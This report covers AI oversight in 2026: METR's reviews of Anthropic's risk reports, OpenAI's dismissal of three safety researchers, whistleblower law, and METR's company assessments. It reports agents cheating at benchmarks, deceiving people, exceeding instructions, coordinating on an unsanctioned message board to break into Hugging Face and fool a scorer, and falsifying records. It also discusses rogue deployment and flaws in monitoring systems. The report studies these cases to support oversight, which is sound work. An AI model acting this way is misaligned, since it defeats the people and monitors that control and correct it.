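A risk report sets out the risks of a developer's models and the evidence for the developer's judgement of them. Anthropic wrote its first one before the policy required any. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) assessed whether the company's models might act on aims of their own in ways that contributed to a later catastrophe. It concluded that the risk was very low but not fully negligible, and presented the exercise as practice. Two other Anthropic employees wrote an internal review, and METR wrote an outside one.

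METR does not take payment for this work. It is funded by donations, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, although the companies it evaluates give it free access to their models. It also helped develop the kind of policy under which Anthropic now writes its reports, so it has some connection to what it is judging.

For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR saw the redacted and unredacted versions of the report, read Anthropic's internal review, sent the company written questions and interviewed staff. METR had more access than in any of its previous evaluations, and it agreed with the company's conclusion.

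The next report dealt with the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. METR reviewed the version of 11 February 2026, then a revision that Anthropic sent on 3 March. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) draws on five passages that Anthropic had cut from the public text and on answers to more than two dozen questions. METR found that the report mostly presented its evidence clearly but would benefit from further analysis in places. It expected Anthropic to update the public report to match the March version.

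METR was less satisfied with the first report under version 3.0, which argued that there was very little risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models automating research and development. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) states: "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion." This criticizes the argument and does not imply that METR thought the models dangerous. METR published an original and an updated review together in May, and again expected the company to change the public report. On both occasions the review went along with revisions to the text, but neither is known to have changed what Anthropic did with a model.

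The August 2026 report runs to 186 pages and covers February to July. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) highlights two risk ratings that had worsened, though neither rose above "low". One was for misalignment, the risk that a model pursues goals its developer did not intend. The other was for known types of chemical and biological weapon, where Anthropic disclosed a gap in its classifiers that had gone unnoticed for eleven months. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, lists further disclosures, including that agents with access to sensitive resources once ran without monitoring or restrictions. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing these things. The classifier gap also shows how narrow the outside checking was, because METR's published reviews of Anthropic's reports have covered sabotage, misalignment and automated research, but not those classifiers. The Trust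 could have used its new powers to request an outside review of the August report, but Mowshowitz notes that it had not done so.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* as "relatively lightweight", and they worked only from the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to cut any part of the review or veto its publication. It did neither, and the reviewers made only small changes after hearing its comments. An unused veto still matters because the public would probably never learn of a review that a company had blocked. METR had already obtained better terms for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which reviewed four companies without giving them the right to approve the industry-wide publication.

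### Has AI doubled the pace of research?

The most serious disagreement concerned the new policy's threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. A model would meet it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The threshold is also met if the company observes or expects a doubling in the pace of progress, meaning as much improvement in one year as it would otherwise see in two. Automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and further acceleration must look likely.

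Anthropic wrote in August that its leading indicators pointed to an acceleration of less than a factor of two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in the private version of Anthropic's Risk Report. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Zinner adds that METR thought the public version understated the acceleration, and that most of the researchers involved, at both METR and Anthropic, leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed the threshold by then.

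The difference between 1.97 and 2 is much smaller than the uncertainty in such estimates. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) came out on the same day and rests on about 11 weeks of work with the company's internal data. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes its estimate that Anthropic's combined benchmark scores had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR judged overall that the pace of progress had roughly doubled, though it would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3. It thought AI was probably responsible for most of the current acceleration. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was giving her own reading of the report and the policy, thought the threshold had been crossed.

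For this assessment METR saw the scores of unreleased models, records of how Anthropic uses computing power, staff surveys and internal analyses. It also conducted about 15 interviews and wrote around 100 pages. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and could freely publish its main conclusions about risk.

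McCandlish defended the cuts in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster. Both reasons may well be sincere, but protecting the company's lead and protecting the public would justify much the same cuts, so a reader can't tell which motive decided any particular one. McCandlish also said that the work was separate from that of the embedded evaluators Anthropic has since let in.

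Five days after METR's reports, Anthropic declared in a filing for its stock market flotation that it had met the threshold. Zinner, whose newsletter article lists a bot as co-author, compares three versions of the relevant paragraph. In October the company warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November it added that this had already happened, and that it might "imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it reported that it had met the threshold, based on what it expects from future models and its overall rate of progress. The system card for its newest model, Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, states that this model alone does not meet the threshold. Both statements can be true because the policy allows the company to count a doubling that it expects.

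METR may have influenced the decision, since Anthropic made the redactions and so must have known what was in the assessment before publication. But Anthropic's own staff were studying the same data, and the wording was already changing before METR published. Investors may have had an influence too, because a company can be sued over a misleading prospectus, which gives its lawyers a reason to disclose early. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on the policy's page.

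Under the new policy, meeting the threshold does not stop training. Anthropic plans to record critical development work and use AI to look for suspicious behaviour by employees and models. It says it is still "evaluating the implications". Amodei has, however, slowed the company down on his own initiative. Tahiti Infos' *Anthropic a ralenti le rythme de développement de ses nouveaux modèles d'IA* reports a six-week delay, planned until January, which Amodei says is unrelated to any incident. The company will extend it if its leaders are not satisfied with their progress by then.

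## OpenAI's safety staff, from Superalignment to the 2026 dismissals

In July 2023, about eleven weeks before Anthropic published its scaling policy, OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a team that would try to work out, within four years, how to control AI systems much smarter than people. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its chief scientist, would lead the team with another researcher, Jan Leike. OpenAI promised to dedicate 20% of the compute it had secured so far to the problem, and the promise sounded easy to check because it included a number. Compute is the processing capacity used to train and run models. The team needed a lot of it, partly because it planned to train misaligned models on purpose and see whether its methods caught them.

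OpenAI closed the team ten months later.

### The Superalignment pledge

OpenAI promised "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* describes this as 20% of the company's total compute, as many people did, but the promise covered only 20% of what OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If the company's capacity then grew tenfold, the same amount would be only 2% of the total. It is also unclear whether the researchers would have that share throughout the four years or receive it gradually. OpenAI didn't clearly promise the compute to the Superalignment team, either. It dedicated the compute to solving the alignment problem and expected many other teams to contribute, so it could have counted their computing time as well.

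Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Fortune (2024) anonymously that the team never received the promised compute. Leike made a similar complaint publicly when he resigned, saying that his team had been "struggling for compute". Leopold Aschenbrenner, a member of the team, later said that the promise had been important in recruiting people and that OpenAI broke it. The company doesn't seem to have published figures for how much compute it supplied. It might even have argued that it was still keeping the promise, since the wording gave it four years and more than three remained.

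The team had also lost much of its protection. Sutskever took part in the board's attempt to remove Sam Altman, the chief executive, in November 2023. Altman returned within days, and three directors who focused on the safety of advanced AI lost their seats, according to Fortune (2024). On 14 May 2024 Sutskever announced he was leaving, and Leike resigned straight afterwards. Leike said that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". On 17 May OpenAI said it was shutting the team down and moving its members to other research groups.

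Sutskever and Leike had been responsible for the research, but OpenAI did not publicly make anyone responsible for supplying the compute. It set no delivery schedule and no way to measure what it had delivered. If the team received too little, its leaders could only ask the executives who had allocated the compute, and those executives needed the same chips for products. Anthropic's policy at least had a named officer and required reports to the board. OpenAI could similarly have had its finance staff report to the board each quarter how many chip-hours the team had used and how many it was due. A director could then have asked about a shortfall before the team was disbanded.

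Others left besides Sutskever and Leike. Transformer counted eight people known for their concern about safety who had recently left OpenAI. *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking*, by Woo and Palazzolo, reported that two of them, Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, had lost their jobs in April 2024 over alleged leaks. Aschenbrenner said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance, gave up his equity in OpenAI so that he could criticise it. After a public outcry, the company said it would not take equity from former employees who refused to sign its exit agreement. In a letter published by Senator Schatz's office, US senators noted that OpenAI requires its suppliers to protect whistleblowers from retaliation and asked whether it does so itself.

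The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed whether models could cause catastrophes, at the end of July 2026. OpenAI told TNW that it had not. TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) notes that both sides agree on the new arrangement, in which senior researchers handle biological, cyber and self-improvement risks separately and report to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. This puts the people who analyse a risk next to the engineers who can reduce it, whereas warnings can pile up unread in a central team. But it may leave nobody below Jain with a view of all the risks.

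### Three researchers and their outside contacts

At the end of September 2026 OpenAI dismissed three more safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni worked on monitorability, the extent to which people can tell what a model is doing by reading its reasoning. Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. In 2025, before joining OpenAI, the two were lead authors on an influential paper arguing that developers should preserve monitorability. Wang, a co-author, had led a team at the UK's AI Security Institute. At OpenAI she helped run the programme on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. She had also coined the term "pacing" for slowing AI development so that safety work could catch up, and had signed a petition for it with hundreds of colleagues.

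Part of their work required cooperation with outside organizations. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July, OpenAI allowed METR and Redwood Research, another non-profit, to examine its internal records. Korbak was METR's main technical contact. *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal article republished by Hindustan Times, describes disagreement over how much METR should see. OpenAI says that Mia Glaese, its vice-president of research and safety, wanted to keep the company's intellectual property away from third parties. Korbak says he warned colleagues that METR would not get enough access.

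Balesni was trying to get rival developers to agree not to build models whose reasoning people can't read. Ryan Greenblatt, then Redwood's chief scientist, had drafted one such proposal, and Balesni and others at OpenAI had written a similar one by August. Balesni says he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive, and sent Greenblatt a version without company secrets after OpenAI authorised him to speak with Greenblatt. METR hired Greenblatt as a contractor to help with the Hugging Face logs, and Korbak communicated with him through OpenAI's Slack and Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

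On 1 September The Information reported that Astra, OpenAI's newest model, used a technique that made it more powerful but made its thinking less visible. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called the reporting confused. Eight days later Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) published a letter asking why OpenAI had released Astra after acknowledging that it would be harder to monitor. OpenAI opened an investigation into the leak.

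### The dismissals

In September, OpenAI's security staff called the three researchers and some others into meetings. They asked the three to unlock their personal phones and saw that some had set their Signal chats with an outside researcher to delete messages automatically. Balesni says the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker. About a week later, OpenAI summoned the three to separate meetings at 2 p.m. and fired them.

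The exact day of the dismissals is uncertain. *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*, in the Free Press Journal, gives it as 1 October. But CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026) is time-stamped 2:04 p.m. Eastern time that day, or 11:04 a.m. in San Francisco. If the meetings were at 2 p.m. in San Francisco, they must have taken place by 30 September. In early October both sides said the dismissals had happened "last week", which suggests 28, 29 or 30 September. The phone inspections would then fall around 21 to 23 September.

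The three say OpenAI never told them in writing what they had mishandled, so the table lists the reasons they remember hearing.

| | Reason given, by the researcher's account | The researcher's answer | OpenAI's public comment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korbak | How he communicated with METR; using "unsanctioned channels" | Talking to METR was his job; disappearing messages are ordinary security practice | Signal was not an approved channel, but using it was not the only reason |
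| Balesni | Speaking too much to outside safety organisations; disappearing messages | He had permission to talk to Greenblatt and took out sensitive details | Same comment about Signal |
| Wang | Repeatedly accessing an executive's email | She had the access for recruiting and had asked IT to remove it; she opened a sensitive email by mistake and reported it within minutes | The access itself was not a problem |

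OpenAI's public claims about all three have mostly been general. It says they violated "clear policies on handling sensitive information". It told NPR that each had done so more than once and that the misconduct went beyond their work with an outside evaluator, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). It also says it has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. The researchers deny sharing any confidential information outside the company or being the source of the story in The Information. Greenblatt also denies leaking to reporters.

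The two sides agree on more than their statements suggest. Korbak doesn't dispute that he used Signal with disappearing messages, and Wang accepts that she opened an email meant for someone else. OpenAI accepts that Wang's access was not itself an offence, and its comment about Signal implies that using the app was a reason for at least one dismissal. But OpenAI has not published the policies it says the researchers broke, the information it says they mishandled or the findings of its investigation. Without these, outsiders can't tell whether the researchers broke a rule, or whether others who broke the same rule kept their jobs.

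The researchers also have no proof of OpenAI's motive. Korbak believes it fired him for warning about the loss of monitorability, and Balesni has called the dismissals pretextual. The sequence of events fits that explanation, but it also fits a leak investigation in which OpenAI found employees in contact with its main suspect through messages that no longer existed. Without those messages, neither OpenAI nor Korbak can use them to show whether he sent Greenblatt a secret. Balesni later said part of him wished the explanation were "a badly executed investigation mixed with paranoia and lack of sleep", according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*.

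Outsiders had faced the same difficulty earlier in the year, when OpenAI fired a senior safety executive who had opposed a plan to allow AI erotica on ChatGPT. KFGO's *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week* reports that OpenAI accused her of discriminating against a male colleague, and that she called the accusation "absolutely false". Employers often have good legal reasons to say little about a dismissal, but a company that does so every time will struggle to convince its remaining staff that any particular dismissal had nothing to do with safety.

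### The letter of 8 October

Korbak, Wang and Balesni addressed their letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee and two internal advisory bodies. The committee is part of the board, and OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* describes it as an independent oversight committee chaired by Zico Kolter. The three published the letter on Thursday 8 October but must have sent it earlier, since OpenAI circulated an internal memo answering it on the 7th.

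The dismissed staff asked OpenAI to keep Altman's 12 September promise to give independent evaluators continuing, employee-like access. They also asked it not to use the dismissals as a reason to drop METR and, for as long as safety depends on monitoring, to stop making its models harder to monitor. They did not ask for their jobs back, but they wanted the company to reaffirm that staff may raise concerns and to write down how employees may work with outside safety organisations, "so that no one has to guess where the shifting lines now are".

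OpenAI's research leaders replied publicly on 9 October. In their note, printed by The Indian Express (2026), they agreed that preserving monitorability requires a commitment from the whole industry, including OpenAI. They also said that OpenAI was finalising contracts with outside assessors, and the company announced agreements in November. The internal memo said OpenAI "strongly" agreed with the letter's recommendations. In the public note, however, the research leaders did not promise to write the rules that the three had asked for, and said only that many of the company's researchers already work productively with outside safety organisations.

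Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI would have expressed support for these recommendations whether or not it meant to follow them. He regards clear rules on outside contacts as a key early test. Such rules would be easier to check than a general commitment to openness, because it is a matter of fact whether the company has issued them to its staff.

### Deciding what an evaluator may see

An evaluator investigating an incident can't list in advance everything it will need to know. For example, it finds a strange log entry and asks the employee who understands that part of the system. A useful answer might touch on how the company trained the model. The employee has to decide what to say, often quickly. If no rule covers the question, nobody finds out whether the answer was acceptable until somebody objects. The employer then judges the answer, perhaps after a leak has made everyone suspicious.

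Monitorability is especially hard to discuss without revealing confidential information, because whether a model writes out its reasoning in words depends partly on its architecture, the basic design of the network, which developers guard closely. Balesni could hardly negotiate limits on architectures whose reasoning people can't read without discussing architectures to some extent. OpenAI's worry was also reasonable, since even a well-meaning employee can reveal information that would be very valuable to a competitor.

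The letter says of the Hugging Face investigation that "internal policies were being developed in real time", while OpenAI says its policies were clear. Both statements could be true if OpenAI had a clear general rule about confidential information but had not explained how the rule applied to an investigator the company itself had let in.

Employees who don't know what they're allowed to share will probably say less, and an evaluator usually can't tell what they've withheld. Korbak told the Wall Street Journal that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to third parties. Wang worried that staff would be too frightened "to tell the auditors what's really going on". These are second-hand reports from people in a dispute with the company, and there is no survey of OpenAI's staff to check them against, but the incentive to say less is clear.

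Written sharing rules would remove much of the guesswork. In October Anthropic told its employees that they should share information with METR, except in certain categories, such as model architectures, which it thought likely to leak. Employees there can assume that an answer is allowed unless it falls into one of those categories. If a rule instead forbids everything a manager has not approved, employees carry the risk whenever the rule is unclear. But the company writes the exceptions, so it can exclude whatever it would rather not discuss. Anthropic's exception for architectures would have made Balesni's position clearer, but mostly because he would have known that he couldn't discuss part of the problem he was trying to solve.

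Designated contacts are employees whose job is to answer an evaluator's questions. They speed up cooperation, and the company knows whom to ask about what it has disclosed. But the evaluator may hear mainly from people the company picked. Korbak's case suggests that the title alone gives little protection. He was a designated contact, and by his account OpenAI fired him over how he made contact. Designated contacts would need a written description of what they may share, a channel that records their exchanges, and a superior who can settle doubtful cases the same day and whose approval binds the company.

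A protected channel lets an employee report a danger or a breach to a board committee, a regulator or sometimes an evaluator, with a promise that the employer won't retaliate. It is the only one of these arrangements that works when the managers who approve disclosures are the problem. Anthropic's policy has such a channel for suspected breaches. But an employee who explains a log entry to METR isn't accusing anyone, so a channel built for accusations would cover very little of an evaluator's daily contact with staff. Anonymity is also hard to keep when only three or four people know the reported fact.

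For Korbak, written rules and a channel that kept a record would probably have mattered most. Balesni says he had permission, and a dated message granting it would have made the dispute much shorter. Wang's problem had little to do with evaluators. She mainly needed an IT department that removed her access when she asked.

### Whistleblower law in California and Europe

California's Senate Bill 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has been in force since 1 January 2026. It forbids frontier developers to retaliate against "covered employees", those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, who make certain disclosures. The protection applies if the employee has reasonable cause to believe that the developer has broken the Act, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic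 risk. The Act defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

It also protects employees only if they make the disclosure to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, someone with authority over them, or a covered colleague who can investigate or correct the problem. Large developers must run an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to the person who reported a concern, and tell officers and directors about the reports every quarter.

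All three researchers could probably claim to be covered employees, though Wang's job might make that harder to argue. But their conversations with METR and Greenblatt, including the activity for which Korbak says he lost his job, seem to fall outside the Act. Its list of recipients doesn't include non-profit evaluators, even those the developer has invited in. The list doesn't include the public either, so signing a petition or posting on X wouldn't be covered.

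Their internal warnings give them a better case. Korbak says he told colleagues for months that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents, and Balesni says he took his proposal to an executive and a director. At least some of the people they spoke to probably had authority over them. A court would then have to decide whether the loss of monitorability is a specific and substantial danger or a general worry about the technology's direction. The Hugging Face attack might help the researchers, since it showed what poorly supervised agents could do.

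They would also have to show that the warnings contributed to their dismissal. If they did, OpenAI would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired them anyway for legitimate reasons. A general statement about a breach of trust would not be enough. California's older whistleblower law might also help, but it mainly covers reports of suspected lawbreaking, and making a model harder to monitor isn't obviously illegal.

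A 2019 EU directive protects people who report breaches of EU law that they learn about at work, and since 2 August 2026 this has included breaches of the AI Act. The protection is broader than California's. It extends to contractors, trainees and job applicants, and it doesn't require a catastrophic danger. Once someone shows that they made a protected report and suffered for it, the employer has to prove that it acted for other reasons. The directive also protects people who go public in some cases, such as when the authorities failed to act or the public is in imminent danger.

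The directive would probably not help the three researchers, because it takes effect through the national laws of the member states and they seem to have worked in San Francisco. An OpenAI employee in Europe who did what Korbak did would also have trouble relying on it. The employee would have to report a breach of EU law, either inside the company or to a public authority, and METR is neither part of OpenAI nor a public authority. An employee who was simply helping METR understand what the agents had done may not have reported a breach at all.

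Legislators wrote both laws for employees who discover wrongdoing and report it, which leaves the same gap in each. In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind made a similar complaint in an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They said ordinary whistleblower protections were insufficient because these focus on illegal activity, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. SB 53 partly addresses that complaint by protecting warnings about catastrophic risk. To protect people in Korbak's position, a legislature could add approved evaluators to the list of recipients and protect honest answers to their questions. A developer could promise the same protection in its contract with the evaluator, but employees might struggle to enforce a contract they are not party to.

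None of the three appears to have sued OpenAI or filed a formal complaint by mid-November 2026. If one of them did, the company might have to show a court the evidence it has so far kept private.

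## METR's time-limited reviews in 2026

METR, the evaluator that Korbak was dealing with before OpenAI dismissed him, spent its early years mostly testing one model at a time. Its website lists evaluations beginning with GPT-4 and Claude in March 2023, and many appeared on or near the day of the model's release. By then a company may have been using the model internally for months, and Brundage and colleagues argue that testing the model alone can miss the risks of that use.

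In a progress report of November 2025, METR (2025) made risk assessment one of its three main areas, and said the results would inform how companies manage risk and how governments track it. In 2026 it began to assess companies as well as models. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), written for its donors, argues that assessing a company at regular intervals is a much more promising way to find misalignment risks than assessing a single model at its public release.

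### Four companies join a pilot

METR assessed Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between 16 February and 16 March 2026, and published its first *Frontier Risk Report* in May. None of the four companies seems to have explained publicly why it took part. Anthropic and OpenAI had worked with METR for years, but Google and Meta are not among the partners in METR's list of model evaluations.

The terms made it easy for companies to join. METR charged nothing, wrote each company a private report, and tried not to invite comparisons between the companies on capabilities or safety. A company could leave silently, for any reason, at any point before it approved the use of its non-public information. The public therefore can't tell whether a fifth company began the pilot and dropped out, perhaps because it disliked its private report.

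Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought. The companies also shared non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast progress was. Some of the incidents METR analysed came from private reports by the companies.

METR then asked each company which non-public facts it could publish. Neal & Leroy, the law firm that advised METR on the agreements, says the finished report is more than 300 pages long. METR showed the companies a draft a week before publication, but only as a courtesy. It made minor corrections and additions in response to their comments.

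The report states at the top that, except where the text notes otherwise, no redacted information was important to its conclusions. METR decided what counted as important, and calls this a subjective judgement. The companies removed some interesting supporting details without any note in the text. METR also contested relatively few redactions, and sometimes dropped an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, partly because its work depends on good relations with the companies. METR stands by its conclusions, but readers can't assume it had no complaint about a practice just because the report doesn't criticise it.

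According to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026), a METR researcher also spent three weeks inside Anthropic testing how the company monitors its AI agents, in a collaboration initiated by an Anthropic employee. The researcher found weaknesses, which Anthropic was patching as they came to light.

### What the pilot concluded

METR examined whether AI agents working inside these companies had the means, motive and opportunity to start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents could plausibly have started a small one, but could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept it running if the company made shutting it down a high priority.

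The agents could finish some software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, if progress was easy to check. They were much worse at strategic judgement and stealth. When a task was hard, they routinely deceived people or exceeded their instructions to finish it or appear to. 80,000 Hours reports that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts at one difficult programming task. But outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no case in which agents had done something egregious to gain long-term power.

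Part of the reassurance came from METR's finding that the most advanced models had to write out their reasoning to solve hard problems, so monitors that read it were likely to work. METR based this finding on tests and on what the companies told it about their models' architecture. But the finding was about the models of February and March, and may not hold for later ones such as Astra, whose reasoning is less visible. METR itself had expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

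### Six days at OpenAI

In early July OpenAI gave tens of thousands of agents tasks from ExploitGym, a benchmark that tests whether a model can exploit known flaws in software. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30–40% of its target programs can't be exploited in the way the task requires, and agents given these tasks began looking for ways to cheat. Many found each other, shared what they had learned, and broke into Hugging Face's servers.

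This was close to the behaviour METR had described in the spring, though on a much larger scale. The Decoder reported that METR responded by calling for companies to log incidents systematically and to have independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the investigation. On 29 July OpenAI agreed to give METR access.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes an investigation at OpenAI by Wijk and Cotra of METR and Greenblatt of Redwood. They planned to spend two days there, but the company invited them back twice in August, for a total of six days. METR again took no payment, but the three had free use of OpenAI's models and estimate that they used about $400,000 worth.

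The agreement set seven questions, six of which resembled ones METR had already proposed for such investigations. OpenAI added the last, on whether the benchmark had contributed to the agents' behaviour. This was a sensible question, even if it might look like an attempt to shift the blame, because the impossible tasks did push agents towards cheating.

About 1,200 agents had used an unsanctioned message board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Of 533 agents active on the board during the attack, more than 90% quickly joined in. Agents recognised that the attack was outside their assigned tasks but thought it would help the group.

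The investigators could also read the agents' reasoning, and Wijk and colleagues concluded from it that the agents mainly wanted to find out how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. The Decoder had earlier reported instead that the agents broke in to steal solutions to the benchmark. The agents expected the scorer to check how they had obtained their answers, although OpenAI had never switched on such a check. About 7% of the transcripts contained records that agents had falsified in small experiments.

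### What the investigators could not see

OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July. It said that a model first gained administrator access to part of its infrastructure on the first date, and that the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face was on the second. But OpenAI had said in a talk at Black Hat, a security conference, that agents had been using unsanctioned message boards in training since May, and that they went on compromising OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. Neither was in scope, so the independent report covers only one episode in a longer problem.

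The agreement also excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its planned repairs. The investigators could not examine how the behaviour had arisen during training, and OpenAI redacted some information about how it had trained and used the main model. The investigators could therefore say a good deal about why the agents attacked, as far as the agents' written reasoning showed, but not what had made them inclined to do so.

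For the first two visits, OpenAI supplied about 285 transcripts chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. For the third, it added 1,196 more, selected by a simple search for agents that had used the main message board. The investigators spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth and could request more data, but they could not search OpenAI's systems themselves. They also could not question the unreleased research model behind about 95% of the attacking agents, because OpenAI had deactivated it after the incident. Wijk and colleagues say they substantially revised and expanded their report after each return visit. If OpenAI had kept to the original two days, the public report would have been much weaker, and readers probably could not have known that.

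The three investigators also had far more material than they could read. The two overlapping sets of transcripts came to about 1,300 in all, many of them millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of one). The investigators gave most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available OpenAI model, and these agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. One agent missed a large amount of data when preparing a draft figure, and another invented differences between two datasets. The agents also tended to accept the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about. About 5% of the attacking agents had also been copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, and Wijk and colleagues say they can't rule out that the model lied to them.

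Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, called the result "not exactly a complete study". The investigators had already acknowledged much the same, but argued that nobody could have done the work in that time without AI help. The numbers of agents and messages are probably more reliable than the accounts of individual agents' motives, because a count is easier to check against the data than a summary of reasoning that is hard to follow even in the original.

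OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the work. The private report quoted more than 100 passages of raw reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public one. OpenAI's comments also led to changes in structure, emphasis and tone. The investigators knew that a harsh report might discourage other developers from inviting outside investigators after an accident, and they say this affected some of their drafting and editing decisions. Regulators who investigate accidents have less need to worry about being invited back.

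Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI published its own findings on the same day. METR's investigation had informed OpenAI's report, but METR did not see that report in advance and had no mandate to check it.

### Monitoring at OpenAI and research at Anthropic

While Wijk and his colleagues were examining the attack, two other researchers, one from METR and one from Redwood, were testing how OpenAI monitors its agents. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* describes the review, which ran from 21 July to 11 August. The researchers could see internal code and documentation and talk to some technical staff, but OpenAI escorted them on site and gave them devices that never left the premises. They found several vulnerabilities and gave OpenAI a 61-page report, and a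 broad summary became public in October.

METR accepted worse redaction terms for this exercise than for the Hugging Face investigation, although both involved the same company and their dates overlapped. METR expects more transparency in future evaluations.

| Review | Duration | Who could remove information | What METR could tell readers about it |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Frontier Risk Report*, four companies | One-month assessment window | Each company, for its own non-public information | Whether METR thought the missing information important |
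| Hugging Face attack, OpenAI | Six days on site | OpenAI | Whether important information was missing, with descriptions agreed with OpenAI |
| Agent monitoring, OpenAI | Three weeks | OpenAI | Nothing independently about specific redactions |
| Research acceleration, Anthropic | About 11 weeks | Anthropic | That redactions existed, and whether findings depended on them |

In its review at Anthropic, published on 5 November, METR estimated that the company's pace of progress had roughly doubled. In a statement reproduced by ETV Bharat, McCandlish says that Anthropic began the process with METR earlier in the year because it expected progress to keep accelerating. METR listed the important evidence that it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing.

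The longer review let METR follow a series of unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* reports that Anthropic finished training three of them between July and October. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. Researchers remained in control and used AI largely as an assistant, though METR saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more.

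Employees using the most capable internal model estimated that AI made them about 12 times as productive, on average. That is hard to reconcile with a company moving only twice as fast, unless people overestimate their own gains or most of the extra work does little to improve the models. In May, when reviewing an earlier risk report, METR had criticised Anthropic's use of a staff survey because of its sample size and framing, and because people answer such questions poorly. The same caution applies to the 12-fold figure, which came from informal Slack polls and interviews. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* also notes disagreement and uncertainty within METR's team.

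The review covered only Anthropic, so it can't show whether the company is unusual. METR had collected information about the pace of progress at all four companies in the spring pilot, but in much less time. It had tentatively planned to repeat the pilot in late 2026, and its website so far lists only the pilot and the Anthropic review as risk assessment exercises.

### After the reviewers left

METR's summary of the pilot mentions no changes that Google, Meta or OpenAI made as a result. Anthropic declared in November that it had met its own research threshold, but METR's influence on that decision is unclear. McCandlish promised a report with the company's analysis and new steps to strengthen safety and security.

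METR can't compel a company to hand over records or act on a finding, but it can publish what it learned and sometimes take it to people with more power. On 30 September, METR's president, Chris Painter, gave a Senate subcommittee written evidence on the Hugging Face attack, similar patterns across the industry, and ways to anticipate later incidents (Painter, 2026, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*). The Senate can subpoena documents that OpenAI left out of METR's investigation.

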